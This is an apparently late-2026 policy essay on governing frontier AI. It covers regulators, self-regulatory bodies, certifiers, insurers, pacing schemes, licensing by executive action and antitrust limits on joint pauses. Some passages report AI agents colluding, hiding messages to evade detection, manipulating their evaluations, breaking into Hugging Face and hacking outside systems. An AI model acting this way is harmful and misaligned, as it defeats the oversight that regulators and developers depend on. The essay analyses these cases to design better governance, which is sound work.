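In *The Digital Gorilla*, legal scholars Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that the trouble begins with how the law classifies AI. Governments treat it as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and they argue that each comparison misses something. They propose treating certain advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This classification is based on what the systems do and doesn't require them to be conscious or to have legal personhood.

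Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and ask how AI changes the share held by each of four actors. If nearly every employer in a city screens job applicants with the same AI system, that system can shut a person out of most of the city's jobs. A product-safety inspector might still find that the system works as its maker described, and checking one employer at a time would miss the problem. To limit such power, they propose polycentric governance, in which several formally independent decision-making centers take account of one another, and checks and balances among the four actors. Their design assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

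The proposal could help lawmakers notice power that is hard to see under existing categories. It is less helpful for deciding who should pay for harm, because a company could try to blame the "actor" it had built. The category also covers systems with very different owners and purposes. Two rival pricing agents aren't one actor in the way a government is, even if they sometimes behave as if they had an agreement.

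### Agents outside the rules

Most of these designs assume that someone can find the agents. An essay published by RAND in 2026 argues that governance focused on frontier models overlooks millions of other models, agents and applications, which are spreading faster than any government can track. It also argues that together they already form a "distributed superintelligence" that can do things no single model can.

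That last claim goes further than *Distributional AGI Safety*, which treats even patchwork AGI as a future possibility. A group can do more than any of its members without necessarily being superintelligent, as most companies show. But the practical problem is serious either way. If there are ten million agents and 80% of them run on models from developers that a rule covers, two million agents are still outside it, and many of those may use open-weight models.

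Rules for agents can reach some agents running on downloaded models, which would still need to register if marketplaces, banks and cloud companies refused to deal with unregistered ones. Registration is better suited to ordinary commerce than to crime, because an agent that steals passwords doesn't need a marketplace's permission. Rules for developers are still useful, because safety training before release affects every copy of a model, at least until a user removes that training.

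### Whether the results would hold for stronger agents

The experiment on enforced rules used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far weaker than today's best models. Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation of agents may not hold for the next. Collusion has already persisted into a more capable generation, so there is better evidence across generations that agents can collude than there is about how to stop them.

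More capable agents might respond better to penalties, because they can work out more accurately when breaking a rule would leave them worse off. But they might also be better at avoiding detection. Pierucci and colleagues describe research in which agents hide messages in ordinary-looking output. In the market above, if concealment reduced the chance of detection below about 20%, even a fine equal to a whole round's profit would no longer deter collusion. The regulator would then need longer-lasting penalties or better monitoring.

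The simulated firms also could not interfere with the program that judged them or move their business to another market. Real agents may be able to do both, and the agents in OpenAI's tests did try to manipulate their evaluations. The current results are therefore a reasonable basis for trying enforced rules on ordinary trading agents, where mistakes are limited and people can reverse them, but they give little reason to trust such rules to contain agents that could attack the enforcer. A more demanding experiment would give the strongest available models hidden channels, a second market and a monitor they could tamper with, and test which rules still worked.

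## Regulators and self-regulatory bodies for all frontier developers

An AI agent powerful enough to attack whoever enforces its rules needs limits before anyone deploys it, and the obvious way to set them is through its developer. Limits on only one developer would leave its rivals free to race, so several proposals would bind every frontier developer in a country.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a regulator like the one that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body like the one that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed competing private certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for rules that apply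 to companies rather than to particular models. Other writers would rely on insurers. The AI Futures Project's proposals go furthest, because they would slow AI development.

| Design | Whom it binds | Who inspects | What triggers action | Who can stop a release | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style regulator (Amodei, June 2026) | Developers of models above a compute threshold | A government agency, or private testers it approves | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The government | No |
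| Finance-style body (Hassabis) | Volunteers at first, perhaps every developer later | The industry's own body, under federal supervision | A planned release | Nobody at first, perhaps the body later | No |
| Private certifiers (Ball) | Developers that opt in | A certifier the developer chooses | Failure to meet the certifier's standards | Nobody, but the developer loses legal protection | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Every developer | Insurers | A change in expected losses | An insurer that refuses cover | Only through the price |
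| Company-based rules (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Companies above a level of spending | Depends on the law | Crossing the spending level | Depends on the law | Not in themselves |
| Compute floors (AI Futures Project) | US frontier companies | Auditors inside the companies | Too little compute for customers or safety | Nobody | Yes |
| Risk cap (AI Futures Project) | US frontier companies | Outside risk assessors | Assessed risk above the cap | The government | Yes, where speed adds risk |

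### A regulator that can ground a model

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared frontier models to airplanes, cars and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if they are made badly. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws that required disclosure, such as California's SB 53, because it thought the risks were too unclear to regulate precisely. Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a set amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers, and the law would need safeguards against political favoritism.

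Aviation regulators do have this power, but they have sometimes used it late. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, but only after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 had killed 346 people. When the agency certified the plane, it left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, who knew the aircraft best. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on developers' employees, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Some models would also be harder to ground than planes. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the regulator would have to catch any problems in testing before release.

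Even perfect pre-release testing would miss dangers from models that developers never plan to release. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A regulator that examined only models intended for public release would not have examined this one.

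### A body that the industry pays for

Hassabis's model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It is a self-regulatory organization, meaning a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government's supervision. American brokerage firms pay for FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Hassabis's version would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling in the American market. (Sam Altman of OpenAI would rather start with an international forum.)

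An industry-funded self-regulatory body could pay enough to attract people from AI labs, and it could start work before Congress passed a law. But it might go easy on the companies that fund it. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, also missed it despite receiving several detailed complaints, so public funding doesn't guarantee careful oversight either.

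The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators of nuclear plants set up an institute to inspect one another, because a second accident anywhere might have closed them all. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with making plants safer. A catastrophe at one AI developer would also affect the others. Unlike AI developers, however, most power companies at the time had local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they learned or spending longer on repairs. The institute also worked alongside a government regulator that could shut a plant down, whereas Hassabis's proposed body would have no such power behind it while its reviews were voluntary.

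Critics of the aviation and finance models say both would protect the companies that already lead. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. AEI, a free-market think tank, would rather let standards emerge from practice and warns that licensing could end up shielding incumbents from competition. A fixed certification cost would indeed burden smaller companies more. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and all the revenue of a startup with $20 million in sales.

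Exempting small companies removes most of this burden, although a growing company would then face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders. The race models in *Racing to the Precipice* and Gan suggest that fewer competitors would mean a slower race, so barriers to entry might make the world safer even while raising prices. The suspicion of self-interest is more plausible for some rules than others. Requiring tests that the leading companies already run would cost them almost nothing, but limiting their internal use of their newest models would hurt them more than anyone else, because those models are the best.

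### Certifiers and insurers

Under Ball's plan, the government licenses several private certifiers, and each developer may choose one and follow its standards. In return, the developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Certifiers could try different inspection methods, and developers could leave a certifier whose methods had become outdated. This would preserve some of the variety that a single regulator might lose.

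Developers could also leave a certifier for being too strict. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax certifier's license, and all its clients would then lose their legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency. This works only if the government notices the leniency before a disaster happens. The plan is also voluntary, and the developer that most needs inspecting may prefer to forgo certification and risk lawsuits.

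Amodei's proposal allows private testers that the government authorizes and inspects. But a later essay by Amodei rejects the central bargain of Ball's plan, arguing that complying with AI rules should not shield a company from liability.

Liability would give insurers a reason to act as regulators. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. An insurer would charge at least $100 million a year to cover it. If better safeguards halved the chance, the premium could fall by $50 million, so the developer would gain from any safeguards that cost less than that. The insurer would also want to inspect the developer, because it would lose money if it misjudged the risk. If the law required insurance, insurers could keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it.

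Liability and insurance give developers too little incentive to prevent the worst disasters. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage and the developer and its insurer had $50 billion between them, they could pay only 0.5% of the cost, and the premium would reflect only that part. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no courts to order payment at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. Developers would in effect pay in advance for disasters that nobody could compensate for afterwards.

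Under American nuclear law, if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance can cover, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to watch its rivals and support common standards, because it would have to help pay for their accidents. The pool would also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, since the others would share the cost of its own accidents.

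### What a rule can measure

A rule for frontier developers must specify which models or companies it covers. Amodei's June proposal and SB 53 both set a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this number before training starts, and small companies rarely reach the threshold.

In December 2026 Anthropic explained why training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute. McCandlish adds that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Anthropic accepted as a starting point when it supported SB 53, left the Hugging Face incident outside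 regulation.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. It expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it thinks it trains models more efficiently. But any fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and equally capable models would soon fall below the new threshold too.

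In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a different measure, called perplexity. He suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Perplexity is a common way to express pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text in the first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure as someone choosing evenly among four words, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

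Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied the next month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI.

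| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score.

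Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies would also keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once when it lifted. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and find one in almost every proposal for slowing AI. They would still welcome a perplexity limit, because it would delay capabilities for a time and give regulators a first standard to improve.

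Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based rules avoid part of the problem. For example, a law covering every company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research would apply to a company's internal models, its security and its treatment of employees who raise concerns, however little compute any one model took. SB 53 similarly reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a government can't use a spending threshold to decide when to step in, only which companies to watch, and the threshold would miss a small company that cheaply distills someone else's model.

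Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and takes some part in more than 90%. Automated monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion AI agent decisions that Anthropic examined. These figures could trigger a rule, for example when AI leads half of the research, but Anthropic currently produces them itself and would be subject to the rule.

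### The AI Futures Project's scheme

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four ways to pace AI, which means delaying the arrival of AI above a stated capability without necessarily stopping all training. A government could start with the simplest and move to harder ones as it learned to enforce them.

The simplest option is a pause on training, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. A government could order this with almost no preparation, but researchers would still find more efficient methods during the pause, and companies could prepare training data for when it ended.

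Compute floors would let training resume slowly. Each company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% to make its models more capable. Auditors working inside the companies would check these percentages. A company would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy data produced by other companies' AI, because otherwise a friendly customer could do research on the company's behalf.

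Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from research run on their safety compute. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would fund it alone but share the benefits with its rivals. But companies would keep their secret production code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real models. For this reason, the project would start with a safety compute floor of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted that compute, and raise the floor as the rules improved.

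Even 25% would be a large change. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July, according to Infobae. If research took two thirds of all its compute, that 6% would be 4% of the total.

The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so companies would progress as if they were devoting 10% of compute to capabilities. By Gan's arrival formula, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed would last about 28 months at that level. The extra ten months is less than the year that the project thinks China would need to catch up if the United States halted.

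To check the shares, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every job its chips run, classify the jobs, and publish the totals every two weeks. Any job that improved capabilities at all would count as capability research. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the rest, and an outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat this basic version by misclassifying work or renting computers elsewhere, but that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with an allowance of 5% could be using 11%. By Gan's formula, its takeoff would then last between 27 and 28 months instead of 33. An allowance of 20%, which Dean and Larsen use in one illustration, would be less sensitive to errors but would slow development less.

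Instead of setting compute floors, the government could restrict which models companies use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have little effect if progress were slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one. During a rapid takeoff, the old model would be far weaker, so the rule would restrain companies most when the danger was greatest. People who doubt that a takeoff is coming could accept the rule because they would expect it to hardly affect companies. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals.

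The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on risk itself, once someone can run it well. Several outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work over the next period would lead to catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average. If three assessors with equal weight estimated 0.5%, 1% and 3% for the coming month, the average would be 1.5%, and a company with a cap of 1% would have to change its plans. It could slow down, withdraw a model that had misbehaved, improve its monitoring, or use a less efficient design that was easier to understand. Each company would have a reason to support safer methods across the industry, because it could no longer take advantage of its rivals' caution to overtake them.

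The 1% a month figure is the project's own example. American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

A monthly cap on each company's risk does not limit the total risk. If the companies' risks are independent, three companies at 1% a month reach a combined risk of 42% in 18 months. Five companies, the number at the American frontier today, would reach 60%. Three companies would also reach 60% if the takeoff lasted 30 months, which could happen because the cap had slowed them down. To limit the total, a government would have to lower each company's cap whenever a new developer joined or the takeoff grew longer.

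The risk cap also relies more on judgment than the other options do. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and it might be hard to tell an assessor who gave in from one who had honestly changed their mind. A hostile government could appoint assessors who would rate the companies it disliked as too dangerous. Compute floors treat every company alike, and bribery is easier to prove when a company has failed to meet a required percentage. But most of the extra time gained from a fixed percentage comes early in the takeoff, when the models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

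The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can replace all of a company's programmers. Its members disagree about whether it should begin now, but all want the government to try a moderate version immediately, such as a safety floor of 5% to 20%.

National rules may slow foreign developers, though only indirectly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, about twice their present lag, if they couldn't follow American developers closely. US limits on compute or AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have less new American work to learn from. This makes a national rule more practical than it looks, but only while the lead lasts.

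### Licensing without a law

The United States already restricts the release of some frontier models, but not through any of these designs. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, which the order described as voluntary. Just Security pointed out that the order cited no law allowing compulsory licensing, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to impose licensing without one.

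The government could also use export controls. The Commerce Department used them on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing Anthropic lose its best models for weeks, other developers are unlikely to treat such requests as optional.

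Critics from different political camps agree that this amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as an involuntary approval regime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework that followed in August as voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic for resisting some military uses of Claude. Axios's *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" that affects one company at a time without clear rules.

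These events show that a government can stop a release within days. But companies can't prepare for a test nobody has described, and the public can't tell whether a decision was motivated by safety or a grudge. Amodei's design would keep the power to block models but add defined risks, outside testers and protection against favoritism. The existing system also delays only releases, so a developer can keep training a model while it waits for permission.

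The administration did not publish its August framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the rules at the White House, while smaller developers complained about the secrecy. The criticism about incumbents therefore applies more strongly to this framework than to Amodei's or Hassabis's plan, because a startup can at least read a published standard.

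### Promises without penalties

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for government help building the tools for a slowdown. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of slowing down, not an immediate pause.

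Two months later, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown to begin, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. The essay proposed three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and finally the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that Amodei would slow down only as much as the American lead over China allows. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but it could not take the second alone, and rival companies that agree on a pace without the government may break antitrust law.

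The White House chose something milder. On September 29, Trump and leaders of the five American frontier developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including any attempt to hack other systems.
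2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work.

The signatories also agreed to meet and set standards. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. For now they create no legal duty, and they don't bind developers outside the six even morally. Zachary Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Gan concludes that audits without a limit on speed leave the developers racing as hard as before.

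Voluntary duties are easiest to keep when they require what a company would have done anyway. They become hard to keep when a rival is close behind and a test has found something alarming, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it reached that point. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the accord can give the right warning and still be overruled. The outside auditor and the board committee might make a warning harder to dismiss, but the accord sets no penalty if a company ignores them too.

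The accord could still have legal consequences if companies describe their controls to investors, because a false statement to investors can break the law even when the promise was voluntary. Dean and Larsen would use this by including compute shares in companies' financial disclosures.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the most concrete change so far, outsiders now work inside two of the developers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

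Evaluators who see internal models can notice dangers that a test before release would miss, such as a prototype that tries to escape. As Fudenberg and Koh suggest, such evaluators could also make new capabilities harder to hide. But Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine or close the bank, while METR can publish its findings and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

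Amodei now wants to make such access compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would bind only frontier companies and would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases, which closes the gap in the June proposal. Regulators could also stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds and leaves a qualified agency to set them, so the agency would face the measurement problem.

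Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would leave three and a half months for each model to help build its successor, and a 90-day wait would leave one month. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, no model could be used in time to help build the next two.

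Some critics think Amodei's outline is too weak, and others think it would be too hard to enforce. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to follow only the letter of the rules.

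Anthropic also said it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough safety work to continue. Evaluators with full access could confirm the dates. Only a law could take the decision to resume away from Anthropic or make its rivals wait too.

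## When competitors may agree to slow down

Without such a law, the developers could try agreeing among themselves to slow down. But competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements like that. This conflict arises only when there are several developers, because a single developer could pause without an agreement.

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves, for example by fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output. A safety standard sets out how safe a product must be, but each company still decides what to make, when to sell it and at what price. Sharing information about hazards restricts companies even less, because each company decides alone how to respond.

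A joint pause looks much more like a cartel, since the companies agree to hold back better products. It could also raise their profits. In Gan's model, the companies earn more in total when they all slow down, so a court couldn't tell a sincere pause from a cartel by checking whether they profited from it.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on cartels, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the key element is the agreement. A lab that pauses on its own doesn't break this law, even if it hopes others will follow. Rivals who merely copy one another usually don't break it either, but an unwritten agreement still counts as an agreement.

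On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs claim the companies reached this agreement largely on September 12, when Anthropic's Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (complaint, quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

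Endorsing an essay, as Elon Musk did by responding that "Dario is right", is not a promise to limit anything. The plaintiffs also cite the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, but American law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. Private talks between the companies could be stronger evidence of an agreement, depending on what they discussed.

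### When a court weighs the effects

If there is an agreement, a court chooses between two main tests. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

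In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that output restrictions are ordinarily illegal per se. It instead applied the more lenient rule of reason because teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on some rules, but the NCAA still lost. AI labs would find it harder to qualify for the rule of reason, since they already sell models without such agreements.

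The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a lab's lawyers would have to advise the lab before they knew whether a court would accept that distinction.

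Companies that wrongly assume a slowdown agreement is legal could owe large damages. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. Their loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million.

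### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows exceptions. To qualify, an agreement must bring economic benefits such as technical progress, give consumers a fair share of them, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place.

The EU also has block exemptions, which approve whole categories of agreement in advance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests studying whether these exemptions could protect safety work. The exemption for research and development seems a poor fit for a pause. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and the exemption generally doesn't protect agreements to limit output.

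The labs would then have to argue that their agreement met the treaty's conditions. Two earlier cases suggest different answers. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, counting lower electricity bills and less pollution as benefits. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. A pause on AI training would aim to protect the public, as the washing-machine agreement did, but it would also restrict technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did.

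### Sharing test results

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. This kind of cooperation carries little legal risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires American courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and testing. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount.

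The kind of information labs share still matters. Suppose one lab tells another that a trick made its model give dangerous instructions in 12 of 100 attempts. The second lab can use this to check its own model. If the first lab adds that the model will go on sale in March at $30 a month, the second can use that to plan its own launch and price. Testing unreleased models would reveal dangers earlier, but it could also show how close a rival was to a release.

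The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this is a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not necessarily for discussing release dates or the pace of development.

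Some cooperation serves both safety and profit. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* described reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wouldn't comment on that work, but said the division was monitoring the area.

### A common threshold for release

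Labs could also agree on the standards a dangerous model must meet before release. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls such a rule a capability checkpoint. To give an invented example, five labs might agree that any model able to break into more than 20% of a set of test networks must refuse at least 99% of malicious requests before it goes on sale.

If one lab meets the standard in March and another in June, the first can start selling three months earlier. The labs still compete, partly over who can make a capable model safe soonest, so they could defend the agreement as a safety standard. If they also agreed that nobody would release a model until all five labs were ready, the agreement would be much closer to a cartel, because customers would wait three months for a model that had already met the standard.

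Like licensing, a threshold can keep competitors out, for example if the leading labs require safeguards that work only on closed models. If they set the threshold so high that nobody could meet it, they would in effect have agreed to a pause. An independent body that chose the tests, published its reasons and let any developer take part would reduce these dangers.

### A joint pause on training

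A pause on training carries the most legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead's 2025 paper compares four ways to organize this:

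- **Voluntary pauses:** Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. There is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing commits the others to stop.
- **A contract between labs:** Each lab promises the others that it will pause. A court could treat this as an output restriction and condemn it outright.
- **A shared auditor:** Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so a court might see the contracts as a single agreement.
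- **A legal requirement:** The government orders the pause, so obeying it doesn't break antitrust law.

For a pause to work, labs need to know what each has promised, check that the others have stopped, and penalize any that cheat. But all of this is evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court.

A lab could instead stop alone and let outside evaluators confirm it, hoping that its rivals would respond as the firms do in *Racing to Ruin*. It would have to be careful about how it invited them to follow, because the FTC can object to an invitation to limit competition even if no rival accepts. In 2006, the agency acted against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose ending a price war.

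### Ways around the conflict

| Route | Who must act | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Can block federal, state and private lawsuits | Hard to pass and hard to correct |
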